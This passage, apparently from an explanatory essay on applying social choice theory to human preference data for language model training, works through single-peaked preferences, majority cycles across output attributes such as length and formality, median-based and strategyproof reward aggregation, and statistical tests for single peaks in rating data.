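| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 20 |

All three raters' preferences have a valley along the length axis. The median ideal is 1,000, which beats 20 and 100 by two votes to one and 300 by three to none. The other three lengths form a cycle, in which 20 beats 100, 100 beats 300, and 300 beats 20. Top monotonicity therefore guarantees a winner but not a full ranking, so it is more useful for choosing one length than for fitting a reward to all of them.

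Top monotonicity is most likely to help when some levels are nobody's favorite. On the refusal ladder, even if raters rank the partial answer below the levels on either side of it, the median ideal still wins as long as no rater likes the partial answer best and preferences are otherwise single-peaked. The condition is less likely to help with length, because a large group's ideals may be spread over most of the range. Barberà and Moreno note that if every level is some rater's unique favorite, top monotonicity is the same as single-peakedness.

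Top monotonicity still requires all the levels to lie on one line. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) observe in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that Black's result does not extend to options that differ in more than one dimension. Two answers to the same prompt can easily differ in both length and formality.

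## Whether an attribute of an output forms a single axis

Black's theorem assumes that the options lie on a single axis. Proposed tax rates do, because they are numbers, but raters of AI outputs compare whole texts. A longer text usually differs from a shorter one in more than length, the length a rater wants depends on the prompt, and two outputs can also differ in formality or caution. Each of these facts is a reason to doubt that the outputs lie on a single axis.

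### What comes with a longer answer

Longer answers usually contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) measured the information in GPT-4's answers by their conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt, and found that this measure rose with word count. When they used GPT-4 as the judge, it preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary answers to concise ones. But it rated an answer pasted three times over, which adds words without adding information, below a single copy. This judge apparently valued the information in the extra words, though human raters might behave differently.

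Longer answers also contain more errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), the share of correct claims in model-written biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has almost nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one.

Shortening an answer can also remove important content. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models that had a stored note saying the user prefers short answers. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it kept fell from 88% to 70%. GPT-6 Luna's median answer shrank much less, from 162 words to 108, and the share it kept fell from 97% to 94%. Even among answers of equal length, Gemini was about 10 percentage points more likely to miss a critical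 item when it had the note, while GPT-6 Luna showed no such difference. Two answers with the same word count may therefore differ in the content that matters most to a rater.

A rater's preferences over length can have a valley when length affects whether an answer includes something else the rater wants. Suppose a rater dislikes every extra word but wants a safety warning, and the model includes the warning only in answers of 150 words or more. If the rater's utility is −1 for every 100 words, plus 1 for the warning, it is −0.2 at 20 words, −1 at 100 words and −0.5 at 150 words. The rater therefore likes the 100-word answer less than either the shorter or the longer one.

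The first premise can hold even when other attributes change with length. If a model writes one typical answer at each length, raters can compare those answers as wholes, and length still puts them in order. The other attributes do need to change smoothly as length increases. For example, suppose a rater values the information in an answer of w words at 3 log(w), and each word subtracts 0.01 for reading time and risk of error. One more word adds about 3/w in information, which is more than 0.01 up to 300 words and less after that. The rater has a single peak at 300 words, which exists only because length brings both information and drawbacks.

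A developer choosing a verbosity setting should care about packages, because that is what users receive. But the resulting ideals are specific to one model. If a new version put the safety warning in the first sentence, the valley at 100 words would disappear even though the rater's taste hadn't changed.

### Making outputs differ in one attribute

To learn what raters think of length or formality itself, a researcher has to produce outputs that differ in that attribute and as little else as possible. None of the three common methods does this perfectly.

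**Controlled rewriting** starts from one output and changes the target attribute. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took correct answers averaging 171 words and used a model to make them more verbose, raising the average to 477 words. The answers stayed correct, so the researchers could test whether reward models favor length over correctness. The method isolates length less well in a study of preferences over length, because a rater may dislike the roughly 300 added words for being repetitive rather than for making the answer longer.

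Rewriting also introduces unintended changes, such as tidier grammar. *RATE* (2024) addresses this by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of length on a reward, a researcher would rewrite a short answer as a long one, rewrite that as a short one, and compare the two rewrites, ignoring the original. Both have been through the rewriter, so unintended changes cancel to the extent that the rewriter makes the same ones in both directions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal rewrites intractable and uses approximations. By its definition, even an ideal rewrite lets other features change if the target attribute causes the change. Lengthening an answer would thus still count as changing only its length, even though the answer also takes longer to read.

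**Length-matched pairs** hold length fixed while another attribute varies. With single sentences, the match can be almost exact. For one test, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found comparison sentences whose word counts differed from the originals by at most 0.05 words on average. In another test, the paired sentences differed only in a pronoun and sometimes its verb, and had the same number of tokens. Because the difference in length was always zero, that test could not estimate a separate effect of length.

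Whole answers are harder to match. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the original pairs. The researchers therefore generated new outputs, asking for lengths within 2% of a target word count, and had returning raters judge the pairs again. They acknowledge that this doesn't separate a bias toward length from a preference for substance, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and writing to a word target may change the quality.

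**Adjustable generation** lets people set the level of an attribute, most simply through an instruction. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for concise, default and detailed answers, and the median length rose from about 500 characters to 1,900. According to the paper, the instruction changed the content as well as the length. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) provides sliders for attributes such as enthusiasm and playfulness. Its examples for playfulness begin with a plain definition of a language model. Further along the slider, the text compares the model to a librarian and adds that it can't see the world as the reader does, so the content changes gradually along with the tone.

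A steering vector is a direction that researchers add, at an adjustable strength, to a model's internal representation as it writes. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found formal tone among the ten most steerable traits in both models it tested, while other traits barely appeared or made the text incoherent. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), steering the toxicity of summaries also shifted their sentiment, but steering their sentiment left toxicity about the same. The quality of the text fell at high strengths. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered outputs scored an average of 44 for relevance to the topic, compared with about 80 for outputs produced by prompting.

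Raters could look single-peaked when they aren't if output quality drops at the extremes of an attribute's range. Someone who always wants more formality would reject the most formal output if it was also garbled, and would appear to have an ideal somewhere in the middle. Researchers should therefore check that quality is constant across the range before they interpret a peak as a preference about the attribute.

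Formality is probably easier to isolate than length, since a writer can often change the tone and keep the facts. Making an answer five times as long requires adding content or padding, so it seems more realistic to study length together with the attributes that change with it, and to report those changes.

### When the ideal depends on the prompt

The same rater may want 20 words on the capital of Peru and 800 on how to repair a bicycle. Some methods for controlling length allow for this. *ACE-RL* (2025) has a model predict an acceptable range of lengths for each instruction. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) tests several ways to set a word limit for each query, one of which uses the median length of reference answers to similar queries. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) cut the length of programming answers by 62% and science answers by 48%, but its fixed word budgets sometimes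 lengthened the already short answers to elementary mathematics problems.

Correcting a bias without accounting for the prompt can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that two corrections for reward models' bias toward length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favored the longer response.

Choosing a level for each prompt answers the objection, if the developer can do so, because Black's theorem applies to one prompt at a time and each prompt has its own median ideal. A reward model scores the output together with the prompt, so the length it scores highest can vary from prompt to prompt. But few raters see any one prompt, so the reward model has to estimate the group's preferences from similar prompts.

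If a single level is set for all prompts, each rater must judge each possible level by how well it does across them, for example by averaging its utility over the prompts. This average may have a valley even if the rater has a single peak on every prompt, as with the earlier rater who was unsure who had asked about inflation.

A rater's average utility across prompts has a single peak if their utility on each prompt is concave, because a weighted average of concave utilities is concave. Once a step along the scale lowers the average, each further step in the same direction lowers it at least as much, so the average can't rise again. Adjacent levels may tie for the highest average, but at least one level with the highest average lies between the rater's lowest and highest ideals.

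Suppose a rater wants 100 words for definitions and 500 for tutorials and sees both equally often. If the loss is the squared distance from the ideal, the rater's best single length is 300 words, the average of the two. If the loss is the plain distance, every length from 100 to 500 words is equally good.

Narrow peaks behave differently. Let the rater's utility on a prompt with ideal p be a bell curve,

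u(x) = e^(−(x − p)² / (2s²)),

where s is the width. With s = 100, a 100-word setting has an average utility of about 0.50. It is nearly perfect for definitions and nearly worthless for tutorials. A 500-word setting also averages 0.50. At 300 words, which is wrong for both, the average is only about 0.14. This rater has two peaks with a valley between them. If s is 200, the average is 0.57 at 100 and 500 words and 0.61 at 300, and there is one peak. In general, the average of two equally weighted bell curves of the same width has two peaks exactly when the ideals are more than 2s apart.

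One remedy is to use a scale relative to the prompt. A "low" verbosity setting can mean 20 words for a definition and 300 for a tutorial, and a rater who likes slightly short answers may want "low" for both. The rater's ideal settings for different prompts then lie close together, so the rater's average preference across prompts is more likely to have one peak.

A single word count can also be a poor choice when all the averages are well behaved. In this example, definitions and tutorials are equally common and raters go by squared distance:

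| Rater | Ideal for definitions | Ideal for tutorials | Best single setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 850 | 450 |
| 2 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 400 | 300 |
| Median | 100 | 400 | 300 |

A setting of 300 words beats every other single setting, but all three raters prefer 100 words for definitions and 400 for tutorials. With separate settings, the sum of squared misses over the two kinds of prompt falls from 365,000 to 205,000 for rater 1, from 40,000 to 10,000 for rater 2, and from 20,000 to 10,000 for rater 3.

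### A majority cycle on two attributes

Even for a single prompt, outputs can differ in more than one graded attribute. Suppose each output is rated as (length, formality), with 0 as the middle of both scales. Rater 1's ideal is (0, 1), a formal answer of middling length. Rater 2's is (−0.87, −0.5), a short and fairly casual answer, and rater 3's is (0.87, −0.5), a long and fairly casual one.

They compare three outputs, X at (−0.34, 0.94), Y at (−0.64, −0.77) and Z at (0.98, −0.17), and each prefers the nearest:

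| Rater | Distance to X | Distance to Y | Distance to Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.88 | 1.53 | X, Z, Y |
| 2 | 1.53 | 0.35 | 1.88 | Y, X, Z |
| 3 | 1.88 | 1.53 | 0.35 | Z, Y, X |

Raters 2 and 3 prefer Y to X, raters 1 and 2 prefer X to Z, and raters 1 and 3 prefer Z to Y. The majority votes therefore form a cycle, although none of the raters has unusual preferences. If the outputs differed only in length, or only in formality, all three raters would have single-peaked preferences and the median rater's favorite would win.

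### The theorems of Plott and McKelvey

Charles Plott showed in 1967 that when there are two or more attributes, there is rarely an option that no other option can defeat by majority vote. With an odd number of raters who all have different ideals, an unbeaten point must be one rater's ideal, and the other raters must form pairs whose members want to move away from that point in exactly opposite directions. A slight change in one rater's ideal is usually enough to violate these conditions.

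*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) states a version for raters who prefer whichever output is closer to their ideal. A median line is a line with at most half of the ideals on each side of it. A point is unbeaten if and only if every median line passes through it. For the three raters above, each side of the triangle formed by their ideals is a median line, because two ideals lie on it and the third lies on one side of it. The triangle's three sides have no point in common, so every combination of length and formality loses to some other.

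If every point loses a majority vote to some other point, a chain of majority votes leads from almost any point to almost any other, including points that every voter considers worse than the start. Richard McKelvey showed this for voters who prefer whichever point is closer to their ideal in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), and extended it to much more general preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979).

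The same three raters show how this works:

1. Start at (0, 0), the center of the triangle.
2. Raters 2 and 3 prefer (0, −0.99), a much more casual answer, by a small margin.
3. Raters 1 and 2 prefer (−1.71, 0), which is much shorter, to that.
4. Raters 1 and 3 prefer (1.70, 1.97), which is very long and very formal, to that.

After three majority votes, the group has arrived at an answer that all three raters like less than the one they started with.

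Despite these results, training on comparisons need not lead to absurd outputs. Feld and colleagues reply to McKelvey with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If an unbeaten point exists, the yolk is that point. Otherwise, its size measures how far the group is from having one. A single vote can move the outcome farther from the center of the yolk by at most the yolk's diameter. In the example the diameter is 1, which is large compared with the distances between the ideals, so three votes are enough to move the outcome far away. When the yolk is small, a path outward takes many votes and often has to go back and forth across the space.

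A large and varied group of raters may well have a small yolk. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended Plott's condition to a continuous population. If people prefer whichever point is closer to their ideal, a point is unbeaten if and only if every wedge with its tip at that point contains the same share of ideals as the opposite wedge. A symmetrical distribution of ideals meets this condition at its center. A roughly symmetrical group should come close to meeting it, and so have at least an approximate majority favorite. Two camps of unequal size with different combinations of tastes may be much further from meeting it.

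McKelvey's chains also need someone to choose the order in which options are put to a vote. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, argue that the lack of an unbeaten option is less serious than it sounds, because the outcome depends on the rules of comparison as well as on majority preference. Developers fit all the scores together instead of holding a sequence of votes. No set of scores can reproduce a majority cycle, so the fitted reward will have a highest point even if there is no majority winner.

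### The median attribute by attribute

A natural way to restore the median is to consider votes on one attribute at a time, as Shepsle (1979) did in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* in response to McKelvey's result. For the three raters above, the median length is 0 and the median formality is −0.5, which gives the point (0, −0.5). This point beats each of X, Y and Z by two votes to one, but it is not a Condorcet winner, because raters 1 and 2 both prefer (−0.1, −0.45).

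For this procedure to be sensible, raters should have separable preferences. A rater's preferences are separable if the rater ranks lengths in the same order at every level of formality, and ranks levels of formality in the same order at every length. The rater can then say how long an answer should be without knowing how formal it will be.

If preferences are separable and single-peaked on each attribute, and the number of raters is odd, voting on one attribute at a time leads to the same point regardless of the order of the votes. That point beats every rival that differs from it in just one attribute. Under these conditions, no rater can gain by misreporting an ideal, for the same reason as with a single attribute.

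Without separability, voting on one attribute at a time can get stuck on an answer that isn't the group's favorite. Suppose every rater likes short, casual answers best and long, formal ones second best, and dislikes both long, casual answers and short, formal ones. If the model now writes long, formal answers, a vote on length alone keeps them long and a vote on formality alone keeps them formal, so the group never reaches the short, casual answers that everyone prefers. Stanford's textbook chapter warns that such dependence is common among the criteria developers use in training. For example, a highly helpful response may be impossible without some risk of harm, so raters can't decide how helpful and how harmless a response should be independently.

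Separability also doesn't guarantee a good result when there are three or more attributes. Suppose one rater wants longer answers, another wants more formal ones and a third wants more cautious ones, so their ideals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three want 0 on each attribute, so the attribute-by-attribute median is (0, 0, 0), which is at distance 1 from every rater's ideal. The point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is only √(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9), or about 0.82, from each ideal, so all three raters would prefer this output, with a little more of every attribute, to the median.

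Preferences by straight-line distance are separable, so the unanimous rejection of the median here comes from how raters weigh several small deviations from their ideal against one large one. If they added up the deviations on the three attributes instead, each rater's loss would be 1 at the median and 4/3 at the compromise, so they would all prefer the median. Raters who all add up deviations with the same weights can never unanimously reject the attribute-by-attribute median, because it minimizes the sum of their losses.

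Nehring and Puppe's *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules* shows that with two attributes, each on its own axis, taking the median of each attribute is the only rule that treats all voters alike, gives nobody a reason to misreport and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. With three or more attributes, no rule does all of this. Developers who want to remove the incentive to misreport then have to accept that raters might unanimously prefer a different output.

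Choosing the median separately for each prompt has the same weakness as choosing it separately for each attribute, and there are far more prompts than attributes. If each of three raters wants a long answer to a different one of three prompts and short answers to the other two, the median preferred length for each prompt is short. Yet all three raters might prefer somewhat longer answers to all three prompts.

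The result also depends on how someone divides an output into attributes, as Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi point out for committees that vote issue by issue. Consider raters who care about how many points an answer covers and how much it says about each:

| Rater | Points | Words per point | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Median | 5 | 30 | 200 |

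Taking the median number of points and the median words per point gives five points of 30 words each, or 150 words in total. Using the median total length instead of the median words per point gives five points in 200 words. Both pairs of measures describe the same answers and the same tastes, and neither is obviously the right one.

Some combinations of medians may be impossible. Suppose the three numbers in the earlier example are the shares of an answer devoted to explanation, examples and caveats. Each rater's ideal is a possible answer, but the median of every share is zero, and the shares must add up to one. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, show that when some combinations are unavailable, rules based on medians must meet an extra condition to be strategy-proof.

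### A median of reward weights

Developers could also take a median inside the training method. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a defense against raters who misreport their preferences to steer a model. The paper proves that in the worst case a single such rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone.

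In their setup, each rater's reward for an output is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and output, such as length and formality:

r(output) = θ₁ × feature 1 + θ₂ × feature 2 + …

The weights θ differ from rater to rater, while the features are the same for all. (Whether real rewards take this form is a separate question.) The method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons to estimate that rater's weights.
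2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the data leave plausible.
3. Take the median of each weight across raters, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the model behavior with the highest average reward under the least favorable of these medians.

The last step guards against errors in the estimates. The paper proves that a rater can gain less by misreporting as each rater makes more comparisons, if those comparisons cover the possible behaviors well.

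This guarantee requires that the model can reach every combination of average feature values within some box, so that changing the average length never restricts the choice of formality. The paper shows that without an assumption of this kind, any RLHF method in which no rater can ever gain by misreporting achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average utility among k raters.

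Kleine Buening and colleagues aim to maximize average utility among raters, and they use the median because it resists manipulation. They show that the method approaches this goal as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The argument relies on the median of many weights settling near their mean, which is reasonable if the weights are spread symmetrically but can fail for a skewed group. If 60% of raters want slightly shorter answers, with a weight of −0.1 on length, and 40% want much longer ones, with a weight of 1, the median weight is −0.1, which favors shorter answers, but the mean is 0.34, which favors longer ones.

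The median of raters' weights also differs from the median of their ideal points. If length is a feature, a positive weight means that the rater always wants a longer answer and a negative weight means that they always want a shorter one, so no weight can represent a rater who prefers 200 words. The sign of the median weight then amounts to a majority vote between "longer" and "shorter", and the best answer under that weight is the longest or shortest one available.

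Adding the square of the length as another feature makes a peak possible. Let x be the length in hundreds of words, and let a rater's reward be ax − bx², which is highest at x = a/(2b). Three raters might have these weights:

| Rater | a | b | Ideal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100 words |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 300 words |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 500 words |
| Median | 10 | 1 | 300 words |

The median weights, 10 and 1, give a reward that is highest at 500 words. The median ideal is 300 words, and it beats 500 by two votes to one. Rater 2 cares more about length than the others, which makes both of that rater's weights large without making the ideal long. If all raters have the same b, the median weights give a reward that is highest at the median ideal, because a is then proportional to the ideal.

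Squared length also violates the assumption about the box. A model's average squared length can't be lower than the square of its average length, so the two features can't vary independently. The paper's guarantees therefore don't apply when squared length is included to allow a rater to have an ideal length.

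## How to test rating data for single peaks

Single-peakedness describes individual raters, and most preference data include too few judgments from any one rater to test it. A rater typically compares one pair of answers and then moves on to a different prompt, and any choice between two lengths is compatible with a single peak. A valley, where a rater likes a middle level less than the levels on either side, can only show up when the same rater judges at least three levels on the same prompt.

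Pooling the choices of many raters doesn't make up for this. Consider two groups in which each rater compares just one pair of lengths:

| Group | Half the raters rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 510, 1,000 | 1,000, 510, 20 |
| 2 | 20, 1,000, 510 | 510, 1,000, 20 |

Every rater in group 1 has single-peaked preferences, while half the raters in group 2 like 510 words less than both a shorter and a longer length. In both groups, raters split evenly on every pair of lengths, so we couldn't distinguish the groups by these splits, however many comparisons we collected.

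Pooled choices can sometimes prove that some raters' preferences have a valley. If 70% of raters prefer short to medium and 60% prefer long to medium, the shares add up to 130%, so at least 30% must prefer both short and long to medium. Random errors that are equally common in both comparisons shrink any excess over 100% but, on average, don't create one. An excess is therefore evidence against single peaks, though finding no excess doesn't count in their favor.

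### The pooled-curve fallacy

Average ratings plotted against length are no better a guide. Suppose half the raters want 20 words, half want 1,000, and each rater's utility is minus the squared distance from the ideal. The average utility at x words is

−½(x − 20)² − ½(x − 1,000)² = −(x − 510)² − 490².

This is a smooth curve with one peak at 510 words, which is no one's ideal length. If 60% want 20 words and 40% want 1,000, the peak moves to 412 words, although the median ideal is 20 words and a majority prefers that to any other length.

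A smooth pooled curve can also hide a valley in every rater's scores:

| Raters | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Other half | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The opposite mistake is also possible, because the average of single-peaked curves can have a valley, as an earlier example showed. So we can't tell from the shape of the pooled curve whether each rater's curve has a single peak.

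### Five levels and repeated judgments

A test can settle whether a rater's preferences have a single peak if it shows that rater the same content at five or more levels of the attribute and repeats some of the judgments. For length, a researcher could prepare answers of 20, 50, 150, 400 and 1,000 words to one prompt. Five answers make ten pairs, so judging each pair three times takes 30 judgments per rater. Swapping the positions of the two answers between repeats reveals which raters favor the left side of the screen. Spreading the repeats over several days makes raters less likely to remember their earlier choices.

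With 200 raters, this comes to 6,000 judgments per prompt, compared with roughly 40,000 in all of MultiPref. Each rater also has a lot to read, nearly 20,000 words if they read every answer afresh each time. Ranking all five answers is less work for raters. But a ranking can't contain a cycle, so it hides some of the confusion that separate comparisons would show.

Three levels would be cheaper still, but too many raters would pass by luck. On an axis fixed in advance, these are the chances that purely random answers fit a single peak:

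| Levels | Random ranking | Random choice on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| 4 | 8 of 24 (33%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| 5 | 16 of 120 (13%) | 16 of 1,024 (1.6%) |

Suppose 60% of raters give single-peaked rankings of five levels. If raters without single-peaked preferences rank at random, about 13.3% of them will still give a single-peaked ranking by chance. The share of raters with single-peaked preferences is then (0.60 − 0.133)/(1 − 0.133), or about 54%.

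### How errors create false valleys

Raters also make mistakes, which can make single-peaked preferences look like violations. Suppose a rater truly prefers x to y and y to z, where x, y and z are three levels in axis order, and errs independently in 20% of comparisons. The triple test reports a violation when the rater picks both x and z over y. Picking x is correct and has probability 0.8, while picking z is an error and has probability 0.2, so the test reports a false violation in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of such triples. If the rater's ideal is y, both choices have to be wrong, which happens in only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of triples. If y is truly the rater's least preferred of the three levels, the test detects the violation in only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of triples.

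The mistakes add up over a longer scale. A rater who ranks five levels in axis order and judges each pair once has a 45% chance of showing at least one false valley among neighboring levels. Taking the majority of several judgments of each pair helps, but slowly:

| Judgments per pair | Error rate of the majority choice | False violations per triple | Raters with a false valley among neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
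| 1 | 20% | 16% | 45% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 9.3% | 27% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 16% |

Repeats are more useful for estimating the error rate. A rater with error rate e who answers the same question twice gives different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 32% when e is 20%. If raters reverse themselves on 32% of repeated pairs, a researcher can infer an error rate of 20%. The researcher should then expect violations in up to 16% of triples even if every rater has a single peak, but errors alone would not explain a rate of 30%.

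To judge a single rater, the researcher can compare the recorded choices with each of the 120 possible rankings of five levels. At an error rate of 20%, each additional mismatch makes the choices four times less likely under that ranking. If the best-fitting single-peaked ranking has one more mismatch than the best-fitting ranking with a valley, the evidence for a valley is weak, especially because 104 of the 120 rankings have a valley and some will fit well by chance. If it has six more, the choices are 4,096 times less likely under the single-peaked ranking, which is hard to attribute to chance. To estimate how large a gap chance alone produces, the researcher can simulate raters who follow the best-fitting single-peaked ranking and make errors at the estimated rate.

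Using one error rate for all pairs is a simplification. Raters will probably confuse 150 words with 180 more often than 20 with 1,000, so with enough repeats it is better to estimate a rate for each pair. Repeats also make it easier to tell errors from valleys, because a rater who picks the same "wrong" answer every time is probably not making a mistake.

### Finding an unknown axis

When an attribute such as tone has no obvious axis, a researcher can look for one in the rankings themselves. Suppose three raters rank four tones:

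| Rater | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plain | blunt | friendly | playful |
| 2 | friendly | playful | plain | blunt |
| 3 | friendly | plain | playful | blunt |

On any axis that fits, a rater's worst tone is at an end. The worst tones here are playful and blunt, so they are the two ends. Rater 1 prefers blunt to friendly, so friendly can't lie between blunt and that rater's ideal, plain. This leaves only one order (apart from its mirror image): blunt, plain, friendly, playful. All three rankings have a single peak on this axis. If three different tones had come last, no axis would have fitted.

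Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk published a fast method in 2008 that works inward from the ends in this way. Bartholdi and Trick had shown in 1986 that a computer can find an axis efficiently. Their method uses the fact that, on a suitable axis, each rater's favorite two levels are neighbors, their favorite three form an unbroken stretch, and so on. Finding an order that keeps all these sets unbroken is a standard problem with fast solutions. Neither method is necessary for five levels, because there are only 60 orders to try, not counting mirror images, but for 12 levels there are about 240 million.

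Ties complicate the search a little. *Single-Peaked Consistency for Weak Orders Is Easy* (2014) uses a definition under which a rater must have one favorite level and can tie only levels on opposite sides of it, so each tie can include at most two levels. A rater who ties three lengths would therefore fail, however they rank the rest.

Rankings are much more likely to fit an axis chosen after seeing them than one fixed in advance. If three raters rank three levels at random, the chance that all of them fit an axis fixed in advance is (2/3)³, or about 30%. The chance that some axis fits all three is 77.8% (Niemi, 1969, *Majority Decision-Making with Partial Unidimensionality*). A sensible precaution is to find the axis with half of the raters and test it on the other half.

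Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because if no axis fits a group's rankings of three levels, adding levels in between cannot produce one. This follows from a result in *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012).

### The largest share that fits one axis

In a large group, a few raters will almost certainly fail, so a yes-or-no test is not very informative. Niemi instead proposed finding the axis that fits the most raters and reporting their share. If no rankings have ties, this share can't be lower than the chance that a random ranking fits a given axis, which is 2/3 for three levels, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five. This is because the share of raters who fit, averaged over all possible axes, equals that chance, and the best axis does at least as well as the average. A 70% share is therefore very weak evidence of single peaks with three levels,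 where it barely exceeds the minimum, but much stronger evidence with five.

Niemi found that cycles become rarer as the share of rankings that fit one axis rises. For three raters and three levels, his figures imply that cycles never occur when some axis fits all three raters and occur 25% of the time when none does. No axis fits all three in 22.2% of random cases, so the overall rate of cycles is about 5.6%. In his simulations of larger groups, once more than two-thirds of the rankings fitted one axis, the probability of a consistent majority ranking approached 1 as the group grew.

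*The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2010) reports that even large groups with random rankings of three options have a cycle only about 9% of the time. The absence of a cycle is therefore poor evidence that raters have single-peaked preferences.

*Partial Single-Peakedness* attributes Niemi's result to opposite rankings cancelling out. A rater who ranks the lengths short, medium, long and one who ranks them long, medium, short have no combined effect on any majority vote. In the earlier example of 1,000 raters, 300 pairs of opposite rankings cancel. That leaves 140 raters who rank the lengths short, medium, long, 160 who rank them medium, long, short, and 100 who rank them long, short, medium. These three rankings form a cycle, and none is held by a majority of the remaining raters. If another 100 raters ranked the lengths medium,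 short, long, they would cancel the 100 raters with a valley, and medium would win. Valleys tend to cancel like this in random data but may not with real raters, so a researcher should report where the valleys are as well as how many raters have them.

### Evidence from deliberative polls

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measured the largest share before and after nine deliberative polls. In these events, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, spends a weekend discussing the issues with each other and with experts, and answers again. The polls covered 13 issues with three to five options each, such as how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity. On average, the share that fitted the best axis rose from 0.51 to 0.61. The gains depended on how much attention the issue had already received:

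| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The three high-attention issues had only three options each, so their minimum share was 2/3, which makes 0.751 less impressive. The British monarchy issue fell slightly below the minimum, at 0.651, because some people ranked some options equally. The largest gain, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven should share tax revenue. Its options had an unusually natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

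Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues, so people did not simply come to agree. Learning seems to have mattered. On the issues where the researchers could measure knowledge, the average gain was 0.147 among participants who finished with more knowledge and 0.052 among the rest.

Raters' preferences on an unfamiliar attribute, such as how cautious a medical answer should be, might likewise become more single-peaked if the raters discussed it first. But the discussion could also change the result. The Condorcet winner changed on eight of the 13 issues, and the best axis changed on a slightly different set of eight.

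The data are also somewhat encouraging for the median argument. Every issue had a Condorcet winner, both before and after discussion, even where only 24% of people fitted the best axis. The published counts of first choices show that this winner was also the median first choice on the best axis in all 26 cases. The match was automatic in 14 of them, because more than half of the people with a clear first choice had chosen the winner, but not in the other 12. These were political questions, however, and there is no guarantee that valleys in raters' preferences would do as little harm.

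### Benchmark metrics as voters

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ran a similar test on evaluations of language models. The voters are metrics, such as accuracy and speed, and the options are the models being ranked. They used results for 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of three to six metrics. For every subject, they tried each possible order of the models as an axis.

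Of the 3,486 combinations, 1,426 (41%) were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. The result depended mostly on the choice of metrics. When every metric measured accuracy, 99% of combinations passed, compared with 33% when at least one measured speed or output length. The accuracy metrics rank the models almost identically, so passing reflects their agreement more than an underlying axis. The test also allows a different axis for each subject, which is too lenient for an attribute like length, where the axis should stay the same across prompts.

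Benchmark data that failed the test often still had a consistent majority ranking. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, only 40% of the rankings on individual subjects were single-peaked, but 81% gave a consistent majority ranking. On OpenML, another collection of benchmarks, four of 80 datasets met any of the three conditions the researchers tested. Forty still had a consistent majority ranking, and another 21 had a model that beat every other. Gordienko and colleagues therefore recommend checking the majority votes directly when the conditions fail. The same advice suits rating data if enough raters have compared each pair of levels. Resampling the raters would then show whether the winner depends on a few of them.

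### Raters without a settled opinion

All these tests assume that a rater's choices express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels do not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that some people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that others form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Using two datasets of human feedback, they report that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not account for the whole effect.

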